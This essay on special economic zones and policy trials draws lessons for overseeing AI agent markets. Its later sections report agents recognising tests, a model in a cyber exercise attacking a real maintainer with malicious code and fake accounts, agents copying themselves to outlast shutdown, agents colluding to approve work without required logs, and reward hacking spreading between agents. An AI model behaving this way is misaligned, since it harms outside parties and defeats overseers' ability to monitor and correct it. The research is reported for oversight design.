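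The claimants allege expropriation only if Honduras takes the position that their rights no longer exist. The claim is conditional because, they say, the government refused for years to tell them whether it would honour the guarantees. They also attack the 2024 ruling, arguing that the Supreme Court had upheld the framework three times before Castro's allies filled it with sympathetic judges under a court president from her extended family.

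Honduras first argued that the companies should have gone to its own courts before seeking arbitration. Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now* traces this argument to Honduran legislation of 1988. The tribunal rejected it in early 2025, as Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025) reports, because CAFTA-DR does not require investors to exhaust local remedies. Honduras then raised further objections to the tribunal's jurisdiction and asked for a separate hearing on them. ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) shows that the tribunal refused on 19 March 2026. The objections overlapped too much with the merits of the case to be heard separately, according to Mealey's *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (2026).

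Honduras argues that no Congress or president had the power to create the zones. If the framework was void from the start, the state gave the companies nothing that it could later take away. This argument has prevailed within Honduras, but it is weaker in international law, since a state can't normally use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

But it may still affect how much stability the companies could reasonably expect. When they invested, they could see that the zones were contested, because a few years earlier the Supreme Court had struck down a very similar law and Congress had removed the judges responsible. They could also see that the new court had approved the new law. Each side accuses the other of packing the court that ruled against it, and both accusations have some merit.

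The memorial is less persuasive on public opinion. It says the campaign against ZEDEs never had popular support, and cites a poll in which only 3 per cent of Castro's voters named the zones as a main reason for their vote. But people can oppose a policy without making it a main reason for their vote, and no member of Congress voted to keep the law.

### What the claim is worth

In their October 2025 memorial, the companies ask the tribunal to restore their rights and compensate them for losses in the meantime or, failing that, to award 1.63 billion dollars. They also want a million dollars for moral harm, such as threats to staff. Press reports usually give an outdated figure of almost 11 billion dollars. Reuters' *Honduras moves to exit World Bank arbitration body* (2024) put the claim at close to 10.8 billion, and IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar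 Claims* (2026) repeated that figure this April. The memorial still mentions 10.6 billion, but as the average value of the business plan if the companies had been free to carry it out.

Even the lower figure is nearly ten times the roughly 166 million dollars that the companies say they had raised. The claim is larger because it covers expected profits as well as money spent. The companies' experts estimate what the business would have been worth without the repeal and subtract what it is worth now. Profits further in the future count for less, and the discount rate determines how much less. A dollar of profit 30 years away is worth about 6 cents today at 10 per cent a year, but less than half a cent at 20 per cent. Most of a new city's profits are decades away, so estimates of its value can vary enormously with the rate chosen.

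### Void in law, open for business

Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but the case continued because withdrawal does not cancel consent a state has already given. Nasry Asfura, who became president in January 2026, signed the ICSID convention again on 6 March. His government says this will give investors "legal security", while Indigenous and human rights groups object that it puts foreign capital first, as IISD reports. The return took effect on 16 August, according to Proceso Digital's *Blindadas futuras inversiones, tras vigencia del retorno de Honduras al CIADI* (2026).

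Asfura's party created the ZEDEs, but his election has not brought them back. *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) still described the zones as legally void a month after the return to ICSID. The Supreme Court relied on articles that nobody may amend, so a friendlier Congress can't simply pass the old law again, and restoring the zones may prove as hard as the repeal was.

Próspera still operates, and the memorial concedes that Honduras has stopped short of forcing it to close. In July 2026 the company agreed to work with a subsidiary of the German firm Merck KGaA on biotechnology projects in the zone, as La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) reports. In September the zone appointed what it called a civil prosecutor.

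The state responded by filing a criminal complaint against two people linked to the zone, for treason and usurping public functions. The attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, said that no act or appointment under the ZEDE regime has any validity, according to *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (Quintero, 2026). His statement may help the companies in the arbitration, because it comes close to meeting the condition in their expropriation claim. A day later Próspera proposed talks with the government, according to *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (El Heraldo, 2026). The head of the National Anti-Corruption Council had already suggested such talks, and Aspra had said an understanding was still possible.

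The tribunal planned to visit Roatán and La Ceiba in October to inspect the investments. It has not yet issued an award. By the end of October, opponents of the zones were mobilising against what they saw as a new attempt to revive them.

### What makes a zone affordable to close

| | Who stood above the zone | Promises to investors | What depended on the zone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2003–04 | Beijing, which controlled officials' careers | None from Beijing for most zones | Often little, but more near the ports | 4,813 zones closed |
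| India, 2007 | Elected state and national governments | Tax exemptions in national law | Little before construction | Some projects stopped |
| Honduras, since 2022 | Elected governments with opposing policies | Up to 50 years, on the company's reading of the treaties | Jobs and some local services | Void in law, still operating |
| Golden Triangle | Lao government, with a 20 per cent stake | 99-year concession | A town that the operator built | Occasional crackdowns |

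The four cases show how these factors make it harder for a government to close a zone. They are too few to show how much each factor matters, especially as China differs from the other three countries in almost every respect.

Guarantees to investors have the clearest effect on whether a government can take a zone back. Suppose a zone does $50 million more harm than good each year. If the government must repay the $166 million that investors put in, closing the zone recovers that amount in a little over three years. If it owes $1.63 billion for lost profits, recovery takes nearly 33 years, before interest. An elected government is unlikely to be in office long enough to see the benefit, so it might rationally leave a harmful zone open.

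Yet the guarantees also attract investors. Honduras had a reputation for instability and might have attracted none without a strong promise. A government can choose a promise that costs less to break, for instance by limiting compensation to money that investors have spent, or by offering ten years instead of 50. Investors would build less on such terms, or ask for higher returns, but the public would know before agreeing how much it would have to pay to change its mind.

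Treaties move the decision about that price outside the country. Without one, Honduras Próspera would have had to rely on its contract and the Honduran courts, which have ruled that its zone never lawfully existed. No Honduran institution can cancel an award made under a treaty, which is why investors value this protection. Citizens may see it differently, since the politicians who gave the guarantees have left office and taxpayers will have to pay any award.

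Dependence on a zone can grow without any formal agreement. Honduras Próspera says that 40 per cent of the people in the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock depend on its zone, and that it has brought them running water and school transport. The figure is the company's own, but the mechanism is plausible, and a government that closed the zone would have to replace those services or take the blame for their loss. The Chinese closures also suggest that dependence makes closure more harmful, because firms lost most where the zones had been most beneficial. China closed its weaker zones and kept the successful ones, so nobody knows how much would be lost by ending the special status of a city like Shenzhen.

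A strong hierarchy makes it easier for a government to act but doesn't guarantee that it will act well. Beijing could close thousands of zones because local officials had no independent power to resist. Farmers who had lost land to those officials had no such power either, so they had little chance of stopping the zones. Voters in India and Honduras had more say, but Honduran voters got it only after the state had signed the guarantees.

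The same obligations could arise in an agent economy. Investment treaties often protect contracts and licences as well as land, so a foreign company that ran an agent market under a government licence might seek compensation if the government tightened the rules. The risk would be greatest if officials had promised stable rules to attract the company before anyone knew how the market would behave. Dependence could also build up faster than in a zone. A town takes years to build, but a hospital or supermarket chain could hand its purchasing to agents within months and lay off the staff who did it. Switching the market off would then require rehiring those staff, unless someone had paid to keep the old system running.

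## Do trials inside a zone teach the right lessons about the outside?

A government that opens a zone as an experiment plans from the start to extend the new rule to the whole country or drop it. This is a strong argument for using zones to handle something unfamiliar, because a mistake in one county does far less harm than the same mistake nationwide. China has run hundreds of such trials and turned about half of them into national policy. But officials held most of them in richer places and spent extra money on them, and the central government did not fully allow for either when it judged the results. A trial of AI agents could go wrong in the same ways, and the agents might also recognise that they were being tested.

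### When a misleading trial is still worth running

Suppose a new rule is equally likely to gain a country 100 billion yuan or lose it 120 billion. A government that adopted it everywhere at once would lose 10 billion on average. If it first tried the rule in 1 per cent of the country and dropped it if it failed, a bad rule would cost only 1.2 billion, and the average result would be a gain of 49.4 billion.

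More generally, let q be the chance that the rule is good, B the national gain if it is, L the national loss if it isn't, s the share of the country in the trial, and e the chance that a bad rule passes the trial. If good rules always pass, and the delay costs nothing, then

value of trying first = qB − (1 − q)[eL + (1 − e)sL]

If bad rules pass the trial 40 per cent of the time, the average gain falls by almost half, to 25.6 billion. It reaches zero at about 83 per cent. A trial can therefore mislead quite often and still be worth running, but most of its value comes from exposing bad rules.

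### Experimentation under hierarchy

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls China's method "experimentation under hierarchy". Officials in a city or county try something new on a small scale, either to solve a local problem or to further their careers, and a patron higher up often backs them. *Institutionalized trial and error* explains that the central leadership then draws "model experiences" from the promising trials and other places copy them, which in Chinese is called going "from point to surface". The ideas are often local, but the central leadership decides which trials continue, protects them from opponents and stops local leaders from going their own way.

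Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, trace the method to the 1940s, when the Communist Party was too weak to carry out land reform everywhere at once. (This is Shaoda Wang, not Jin Wang, the economist who studied zone villages.) In the 1980s and 1990s, Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun made trials a regular step in national policy.

*Experimentation under Hierarchy* (Heilmann 2008) examines state-owned firms, where vested interests and ideology obstructed reform after 1978. Trials gave managers and officials practice in running firms differently, and gradually changed their attitudes. But it took outside pressure, from the Asian financial crisis and the negotiations to join the World Trade Organization, to trigger the broadest reforms. On this account, trials are valuable partly because they win people over, but officials who want a trial to persuade people have a reason to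 make it look good.

In *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, Heilmann also found that trials worked where political elites could profit from new private and foreign business, but largely failed to provide social goods, which needed public supervision and strict enforcement by the central government. Safety from harmful AI agents is more like a social good, since most of the people it protects would have no part in running the trial. China's success in using trials to promote growth is therefore weak evidence that trials would produce good safety rules.

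### Where China held its trials

Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 that mentioned "experimentation points" or "experimental zones". From these they identified 633 trials initiated by 98 central ministries and commissions. The average trial lasted 2.25 years. About 54 per cent led to national policies, and most of the others stopped expanding without being formally cancelled.

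A trial shows how a policy would work across the country only if the trial sites are fairly typical. China's planning commission sets this as a goal in its own guidance. To check whether officials met it, Wang and Yang compared GDP per head in the chosen places with GDP per head elsewhere, in the year before each trial began. For trials in cities and counties, they compared places within the same province. The test for each trial was

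t = (average of trial sites − average of other places) / standard error of the difference

The trial sites were richer in 80.7 per cent of trials. If the sites had been chosen at random, they would have been richer in about half. The difference was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level in 50.5 per cent of trials, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

Starting in rich places can be sensible, because a capable local government is more likely to carry out a complicated policy properly, so a failure there is better evidence about the policy itself. But this probably wasn't the main reason for the bias, which was slightly stronger for simple policies than for complicated ones. The bias was also stronger when the centre had not set a timetable for national adoption, which is when it had the most to learn. Wang and Yang simulated a government that cared about goals other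 than learning, and even that government would have chosen much more typical sites.

They attribute nearly half of the bias to differing incentives between levels of government. Local officials who took part in a successful trial were 22.3 per cent more likely to be promoted, and cities joined more trials when their leaders had more to gain from promotion. Ministries assigned 28.8 per cent more trials to a province when a new minister had previously worked there. The central government also tended to avoid places with recent unrest, so it learned less about how policies worked under difficult conditions.

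### Extra money and lucky counties

Local governments also tried harder than usual during a trial. Wang and Yang measured this with a triple-difference method. If a county was testing a farm policy, they compared the change in its farm spending with the change in its other spending, and with the change in farm spending in counties without the trial. Spending in the relevant field rose by about 5 per cent, and by more where local leaders had more to gain from promotion. When policies went national, counties that had not taken part in the trial did not increase their spending, so they got the policy without the extra money that had helped it look successful.

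The central government could have allowed for this by discounting the results. To find out whether it did, Wang and Yang needed something that improved a county's results but was unrelated to whether the policy on trial, such as a new crop insurance scheme, worked. They used the fees that counties earn when they convert farmland for building. Interest rates affect the demand for property, and gently sloping land is easier to build on, so a change in national rates affects this revenue more in a flat county than in a steep one.

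The calculation has two steps:

land revenue = a × (suitability of land × interest rate) + controls

national adoption = b × (land revenue predicted by the first step) + controls

The first step isolates the part of a county's land revenue that comes from terrain and interest rates. The second tests whether that part predicts the policy's adoption nationwide. If the government had judged policies purely on their merits, b would be zero. But when terrain and interest rates doubled a trial county's land revenue, the policy's chance of becoming national rose by 2.9 percentage points.

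Changes of local leadership had a larger effect. If a new leader arrived during the trial with a career incentive one standard deviation stronger than the old leader's, the chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points.

These effects are modest next to the overall adoption rate of 54 per cent, so luck probably did not decide most cases. A county with more money might also have spent it on lobbying for the policy rather than improving the results, although that would be another reason to distrust the trial. The evidence supports Wang and Yang's conclusion that the central government did not fully correct for local conditions, but doesn't show that the government ignored those conditions.

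Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's apparent effect on local growth fell by 74 per cent when it was extended from the trial sites to the whole country. Counties that resembled the trial sites gained more than others, so choosing policies through these trials tended to favour richer regions.

One long trial shows how a government can correct for this. From 2003, some provinces began to administer counties directly instead of through cities. The first counties were much richer than average, and their economies benefited. The trial later moved to poorer counties, where growth suffered. Wang and Yang calculate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out nationwide. The early rounds alone would have made the reform look like a success, but the trial ended in 2015 and the reform did not go national. Carbon trading, by contrast, went national in 2021 after a single round in five large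 cities and two provinces, all among the most developed parts of the country.

Wang and Yang did not compare trials with adopting policies untested, so their findings are a reason to improve trials rather than abandon them. Their data also leave out local experiments that never won the central government's support. The published version, Wang and Yang (2025), has the same three main findings about site selection, extra effort and how the government interpreted the results.

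Zones probably have the same problems, but the evidence is indirect. Wang and Yang left free trade zone trials out of their main test of site selection because those trials were meant only for certain ports. Zones such as Shenzhen also tested many policies at once. If taxes fall, land becomes cheaper and foreign trade becomes easier in the same place, we can't tell from later growth which change mattered.

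More central control would not necessarily help. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, estimate that the economic costs of centralising Chinese policymaking have significantly outweighed the benefits. In a 2026 summary, Luo and colleagues report that a shift towards central control after 2013 led local governments to adapt policies less to their own conditions. Trials continued under Xi Jinping, but *Policy experimentation under pressure in contemporary China* argues that pressure from above turned them from a choice into an obligation. Requiring every city to run trials could reduce the bias from volunteering, but it might also make officials less willing to report a failure.

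### What financial sandboxes have measured

A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test a product under relaxed rules for a limited time, with a regulator supervising. It is a closer model for a trial of AI agents than a Chinese county is, because the regulator admits individual firms. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created the first one, for financial technology. By 2022 sandboxes operated in 57 countries (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, 2022).

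*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) was the first evaluation of whether sandboxes help fintech firms raise money. It used the staged introduction of the British scheme to estimate the effect. After entering, firms raised 15 per cent more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50 per cent. They were also more likely to survive and filed more patents. Hellmann and colleagues found signs that the wider industry benefited too.

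VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* explains that access to finance was a key objective of sandboxes, since investors find it hard to judge a new product in an uncertain legal environment. Funding was therefore a reasonable outcome to measure, but a firm can attract investors without becoming any safer. If investors treat admission to the sandbox as a sign of quality, funding could rise even if the regulator learned nothing from the test.

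A study of safety would have to compare customers' losses and complaints at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside. It would also have to follow the firms after they left the sandbox, when the regulator no longer watched them closely. A sandbox can succeed as industrial policy without providing evidence on whether its relaxed rules should apply to everyone.

Even a study that measured harm could easily miss rare cases. If a product seriously harms one customer in 10,000 and 2,000 people try it, the chance that nobody comes to harm is

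(1 − 1/10,000)^2,000 ≈ 0.82

So a dangerous product would have an 82 per cent chance of harming no one in the trial. As a rule of thumb, if n independent uses cause no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 2,000 customers this is 0.15 per cent, or 1,500 people per million. The rule also assumes that the people in the trial resemble later customers, which the Chinese record gives good reason to doubt.

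### Which agents would take part?

In a trial such as Delaware's proposed sandbox for AI-run companies, firms would probably choose which agents to enter. They would have reason to pick their most reliable ones, give them easy tasks and keep experienced staff on hand to correct mistakes. The trial would then combine favourable selection, like the bias towards rich counties, with extra support, like the extra local spending.

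Suppose 20 firms have agents that make the same number of deals. At five of the firms, the agents make one serious error per 10,000 deals, and at the other 15 they make five, so the average is four. If only the five careful firms volunteer, the trial will show one error per 10,000 deals. If their staff also catch half the errors before those errors do any harm, it will show half an error. Even though nobody has falsified anything, the trial will then have understated the risk eightfold.

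Choosing at random among the applicants would not solve this, because the careless firms might not apply. A regulator could make participation a condition of a later licence, or hold a second round for firms that stayed out of the first, as China in effect did when it extended its county reform to poorer places. It could also require firms to record the hours their staff spend supervising agents. Wang and Yang could detect the extra effort in China because it appeared in county budgets. If a trial used one supervisor for every ten agents and firms later planned to use one for every thousand, the regulator would know the trial had tested a different arrangement.

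The regulator may also want a sandbox to succeed, because the officials who championed it hope for promotion or because the government wants to attract AI companies. It would help to have a separate body judge the results and to publish the standard for failure before the trial begins. Even then, a trial with a few dozen agents would be weak evidence about a market with millions, since groups of agents may behave differently from single ones.

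### Agents that recognise a test

Officials in China's trials knew that Beijing was watching and acted accordingly, for example by raising county spending. AI models can often tell when someone is testing them, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Unlike the extra spending, a model's recognition of a test may leave no visible trace.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records of AI systems at work came from a test or from real use. There were 413 test records and 333 real ones. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest, so models released since then are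 probably better still.

This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they act differently as a result. The evidence on that is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how a model may refuse a harmful request because it suspects a safety test, or may comply because it takes the situation to be hypothetical. In its experiments, making models more or less aware of the test by adjusting their internal activity changed their behaviour on safety tasks.

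However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Knecht and colleagues (2026) that models' behaviour changes little when they say in their reasoning that they are in a test. Both findings can be true, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. The same paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as intended) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

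An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, illustrates the difficulty. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. The institute left internet access on and ran the exercise without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

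The model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation for the institute's report on the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. The model kept attacking, although when asked separately it often said that an attack would harm someone. So an overseer of an agent market could not rely on asking the agents whether they understood the rules.

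The institute then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack on an outside party in 60 per cent of runs. Of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at spotting a test.

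Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted an attack in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed the targets were real. Still, the attacks were outside its instructions either way, and Mythos 5 had attacked a real person whom it described as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. They also warn that their findings come from cybersecurity exercises and may not apply to other kinds of work.

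Better simulations may reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test setting that the models tested could not reliably distinguish from real use. But evaluators need to check this again for each new model, because models have been getting better at recognising tests.

Unlike a laboratory test, a trial inside a bounded agent economy could let agents make real deals for real customers, with low spending limits, so they would have no simulation to detect. They could still recognise the trial market by its separate currency or unusually close monitoring, and behave better there than elsewhere. An overseer could test for this by giving the same agents similar tasks inside and outside the market, and randomly varying how visible the monitoring was. If errors rose when the monitoring was less visible, the good results would apply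 only to places that monitored their agents just as closely.

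## How do AI agents differ from the firms in a zone?

Governments control a firm in a special economic zone through its premises, staff and stock. An AI agent is software with no warehouse to inspect, and its owner can copy it, rename it or move it abroad in minutes. But a computer can record everything an agent sends and receives, and the agent stops without computing power. Agents are therefore harder than firms to confine and deter, but easier to watch and, for now, to shut down.

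### Location and copies

Goods have to cross a zone's border physically, so officials know where to check them. An agent's owner can move it from a server in one country to a server in another within a day. The agent needs only a rented server, which is even less of a local presence than the nameplate that American banks' Cayman branches needed. This makes agents harder to control, because a government has to tie its rules to the agent's owner or to the companies that serve the agent, rather than to a place.

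Copying also makes an agent market harder to close than a zone. The factories in China's cancelled zones stayed where they were, but copies of agents could keep trading elsewhere after a government closed their market.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence. At the first, a person pays for the agent's accounts and computing, so revoking its credentials stops it. A second-level agent earns enough to cover its own costs but still runs on one host, which can switch it off. At the third level it rents new hosts and starts copies of itself on them. The group then survives if

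copies started per day > copies shut down per day

If the agent starts ten copies a day and the authorities remove eight, there will be 60 more copies after a month. A fourth-level agent also rewrites its methods when platforms try to block it.

Qu and colleagues consider such agents a near-term possibility because the components (digital wallets, rented servers, paid online work) already exist, but they concede there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. One agent reportedly earned about 200 dollars in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. On a benchmark of freelance jobs, leading agents completed only 2.5 per cent to a professional standard, but that result predates the current models and is a poor guide to what they could earn.

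### Speed

A reviewer who needs five minutes to check a deal can check 96 in an eight-hour day. An agent that closes one deal a second closes 28,800 in the same time, so the reviewer can check only one in 300. Customs officers also inspect only a fraction of shipments, but they can hold a suspect container at the port while they decide. An overseer could hold an agent's deals in the same way, but this would lose much of the speed that makes agents useful.

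Competition may push companies to skip such checks. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer agent had a task such as finding a restaurant with the right dishes and amenities at the lowest price. The agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed of response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. In such a market, a restaurant whose agent waited for a compliance check would lose customers to one whose agent did not.

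When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 4.3 per cent with one model and by 65.4 per cent with another. These were 2025 models given simple instructions, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

### New identities

Shell firms let smugglers hide who owns the goods, but somebody has to register each firm, whereas an agent may need only a new account. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that cryptocurrency users can open accounts and send irreversible payments without registering or identifying themselves. Agents can also open false accounts on ordinary platforms, as some did in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity exercise, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

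In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) tested how a market is affected when sellers can easily create new identities. Twelve seller identities offered used cars to 12 buyers over 50 rounds, and one fraudster controlled some of those identities. The fraudster sold only poor cars but listed them as better. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase. When a false identity's rating fell below 0.3, the fraudster replaced it with a new one rated 0.8.

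With three false identities, the fraudster took less than 5 per cent of sales revenue. With nine, the share was 10 to 17 per cent, depending on the model the buyers used. Three-quarters of the sellers were then false, so the buyers were fairly good at avoiding fraud, but they also made fewer bids, about six per round instead of ten, partly because only three honest sellers remained. When Karten and colleagues told buyers to compare each car's price and the seller's rating with the description, the fraudster's share fell by roughly 30 per cent in a market with six false identities. The researchers ran each setting only three times, so the exact figures are uncertain.

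Ratings partly substitute for a regulator in online markets, because a seller with a good reputation could lose it by behaving badly. That deterrent weakens when sellers can freely switch to new names.

### Smuggling when attempts are free

In the earlier smuggling example, a trader moved goods worth 100 dollars past a 25 per cent tariff, at a handling cost of 5 dollars and the risk of a 50-dollar fine. If an agent does the handling for nothing, the chance of detection needed to deter the trader becomes

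p = (25 − 0) / (100 + 50) = 16.7 per cent

instead of 13.3. Inspectors who recognise half the frauds they look at would have to open a third of all consignments instead of 27 per cent. This is a modest change, because handling was never a large part of the cost. It makes much more difference if the trader also has less to lose.

| Handling cost | What the trader loses if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter |
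|---|---|---|
| 5 dollars | Goods and fine | 13.3% |
| Nothing | Goods and fine | 16.7% |
| Nothing | Goods only, because the fine can't reach the owner | 25% |
| Nothing | Nothing, because the goods are a copy of a file and no fine can reach the owner | 100% |

In the last case a failed attempt is free, so it's worth trying again as long as there is any chance of success. If the overseer stops each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

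chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − pⁿ

An overseer who stops 99 per cent of attempts has a 99.3 per cent chance of missing at least one in 500. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the overseer could miss only about one attempt in 10,000. A treasury can tolerate a few successful attempts because each costs it only 25 dollars, but a single successful copy of a hospital's patient records may do all the damage.

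Repeated attempts also leave more evidence. If the overseer notices only 1 per cent of attempts, there is a 99.3 per cent chance of noticing at least one of 500. The overseer can then stop the rest if that attempt leads to the person behind them, but learns very little if it leads to an account opened a minute earlier and already abandoned. Being able to trace an agent to its owner therefore matters more as attempts get cheaper.

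Software could inspect every transaction, which no customs service can do with containers, but people would have to deal with the false alarms. Suppose a market handles a million transactions a day, of which 1,000 are forbidden. If the software recognises half of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the permitted ones, it raises 10,490 alerts (500 + 9,990), of which fewer than one in 20 are correct. Checking them at five minutes each would take about 109 full-time reviewers. Someone who wanted to hide a forbidden transaction could lengthen the queue by sending thousands of harmless ones that look suspicious.

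### Records

Digital records make AI agents easier to control than firms in a zone. An overseer can reread an agent's messages months later, but nobody can inspect a container once it has left the zone. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts in one review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

A log is useful only if somebody reads it. In 2026, some test environments that their operators believed were closed turned out to have live internet access (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026; OpenAI, 2026). In Anthropic's case, about three months passed before anyone noticed.

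A payment record also doesn't show that the buyer got what the agent paid for. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agent commerce, cites an unaudited estimate that agents on one platform did more than $3 million of business with each other without escrow or verification.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, notes that a single firm's logs can't show whether agents at several firms are fixing prices or are all about to sell at once. Reading the agents' written reasoning isn't enough either. In one experiment described in the survey, the model whose written reasoning most accurately reflected its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. An overseer would need records from the whole market, which companies may be unwilling to share.

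### Credentials and suppliers

Revoking an agent's credentials is quicker than closing a factory, but it may not end the misconduct. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work on code. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after seeing the complete log. The logs were too long for the message channel, so the agents could obey only by rejecting everything. But they earned points for correct verdicts, and usually earned more by approving. Cahyono saved 45 histories in which both agents had begun to approve work without the log, and resumed each one under different conditions, for a total of 1,325 runs.

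Replacing one of the two agents had limited success. With the reward switched off, the newcomer never broke the rule, but the old agent kept approving in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward still on, both agents soon broke the rule again in half the runs with one model and in most or all runs with the other two.

Two other measures worked better. When Cahyono stopped the reward and erased both agents' memories, the misconduct ended in every case. It also ended when the channel could carry complete logs, even though the agents remembered everything. Accepting a summary because the full log won't fit is a mild offence, and many people would do the same. Still, the experiment suggests that an overseer should look into why agents broke a rule before removing them.

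Cahyono's method gives overseers of AI agents an advantage over zone regulators, who cannot rerun the past to see how a corrupt customs post would have acted under a different rule. An overseer who has saved an agent's state can restore it and run this test dozens of times.

Agents also depend on companies that provide computing power, AI models and payment services, and each can cut them off. An overseer could use these companies as gatekeepers, as the Federal Reserve used banks, but agents don't depend equally on all three. An owner can run a freely downloadable model without asking its developer, and Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the protocol level. Computing power is probably the hardest to do without, although an agent that can move between hosts needs only one host willing to accept it as a customer.

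### How agents influence each other

Firms in a zone learn from their neighbours which rules the authorities enforce. Agents that share a workspace can do this within minutes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments (with the design and analysis fixed in advance) on 20,111 agents, using six leading models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Vaid instructed agents not to write code aimed at the test, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

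In most experiments, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. The figures below come from several experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
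| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |
| A cheat with no mark, and the same warning from an honest agent | 20% |

Vaid thinks agents treat acceptance as permission. The cheat also showed them a method that worked, which would explain why so many copied it after the reviewer had rejected it. In an agent market, one mistaken approval could therefore do more harm than the transaction itself, and a later correction would only partly undo it. Warnings worked much better before the system had approved anything.

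Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. After three rounds, the cheating rate was 12 per cent in networks where the honest agents posted warnings and 30 per cent where they stayed silent.

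These results do not apply to all agents or tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In the large networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. An overseer might get more protection from controlling which models enter a market than from watching all of them closely.

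Agents can also fail as a group without copying each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Anthropic models and about 30 runs for each arrangement. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between them.

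With one model, Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The same model's team did only 3 points worse on another task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Tests of a single agent would therefore have poorly predicted how a team would behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on one part, and often nobody tested the whole program or fixed the harm it would cause. Across all five models, the gap averaged 24 points but shrank to 4 after the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the news task.

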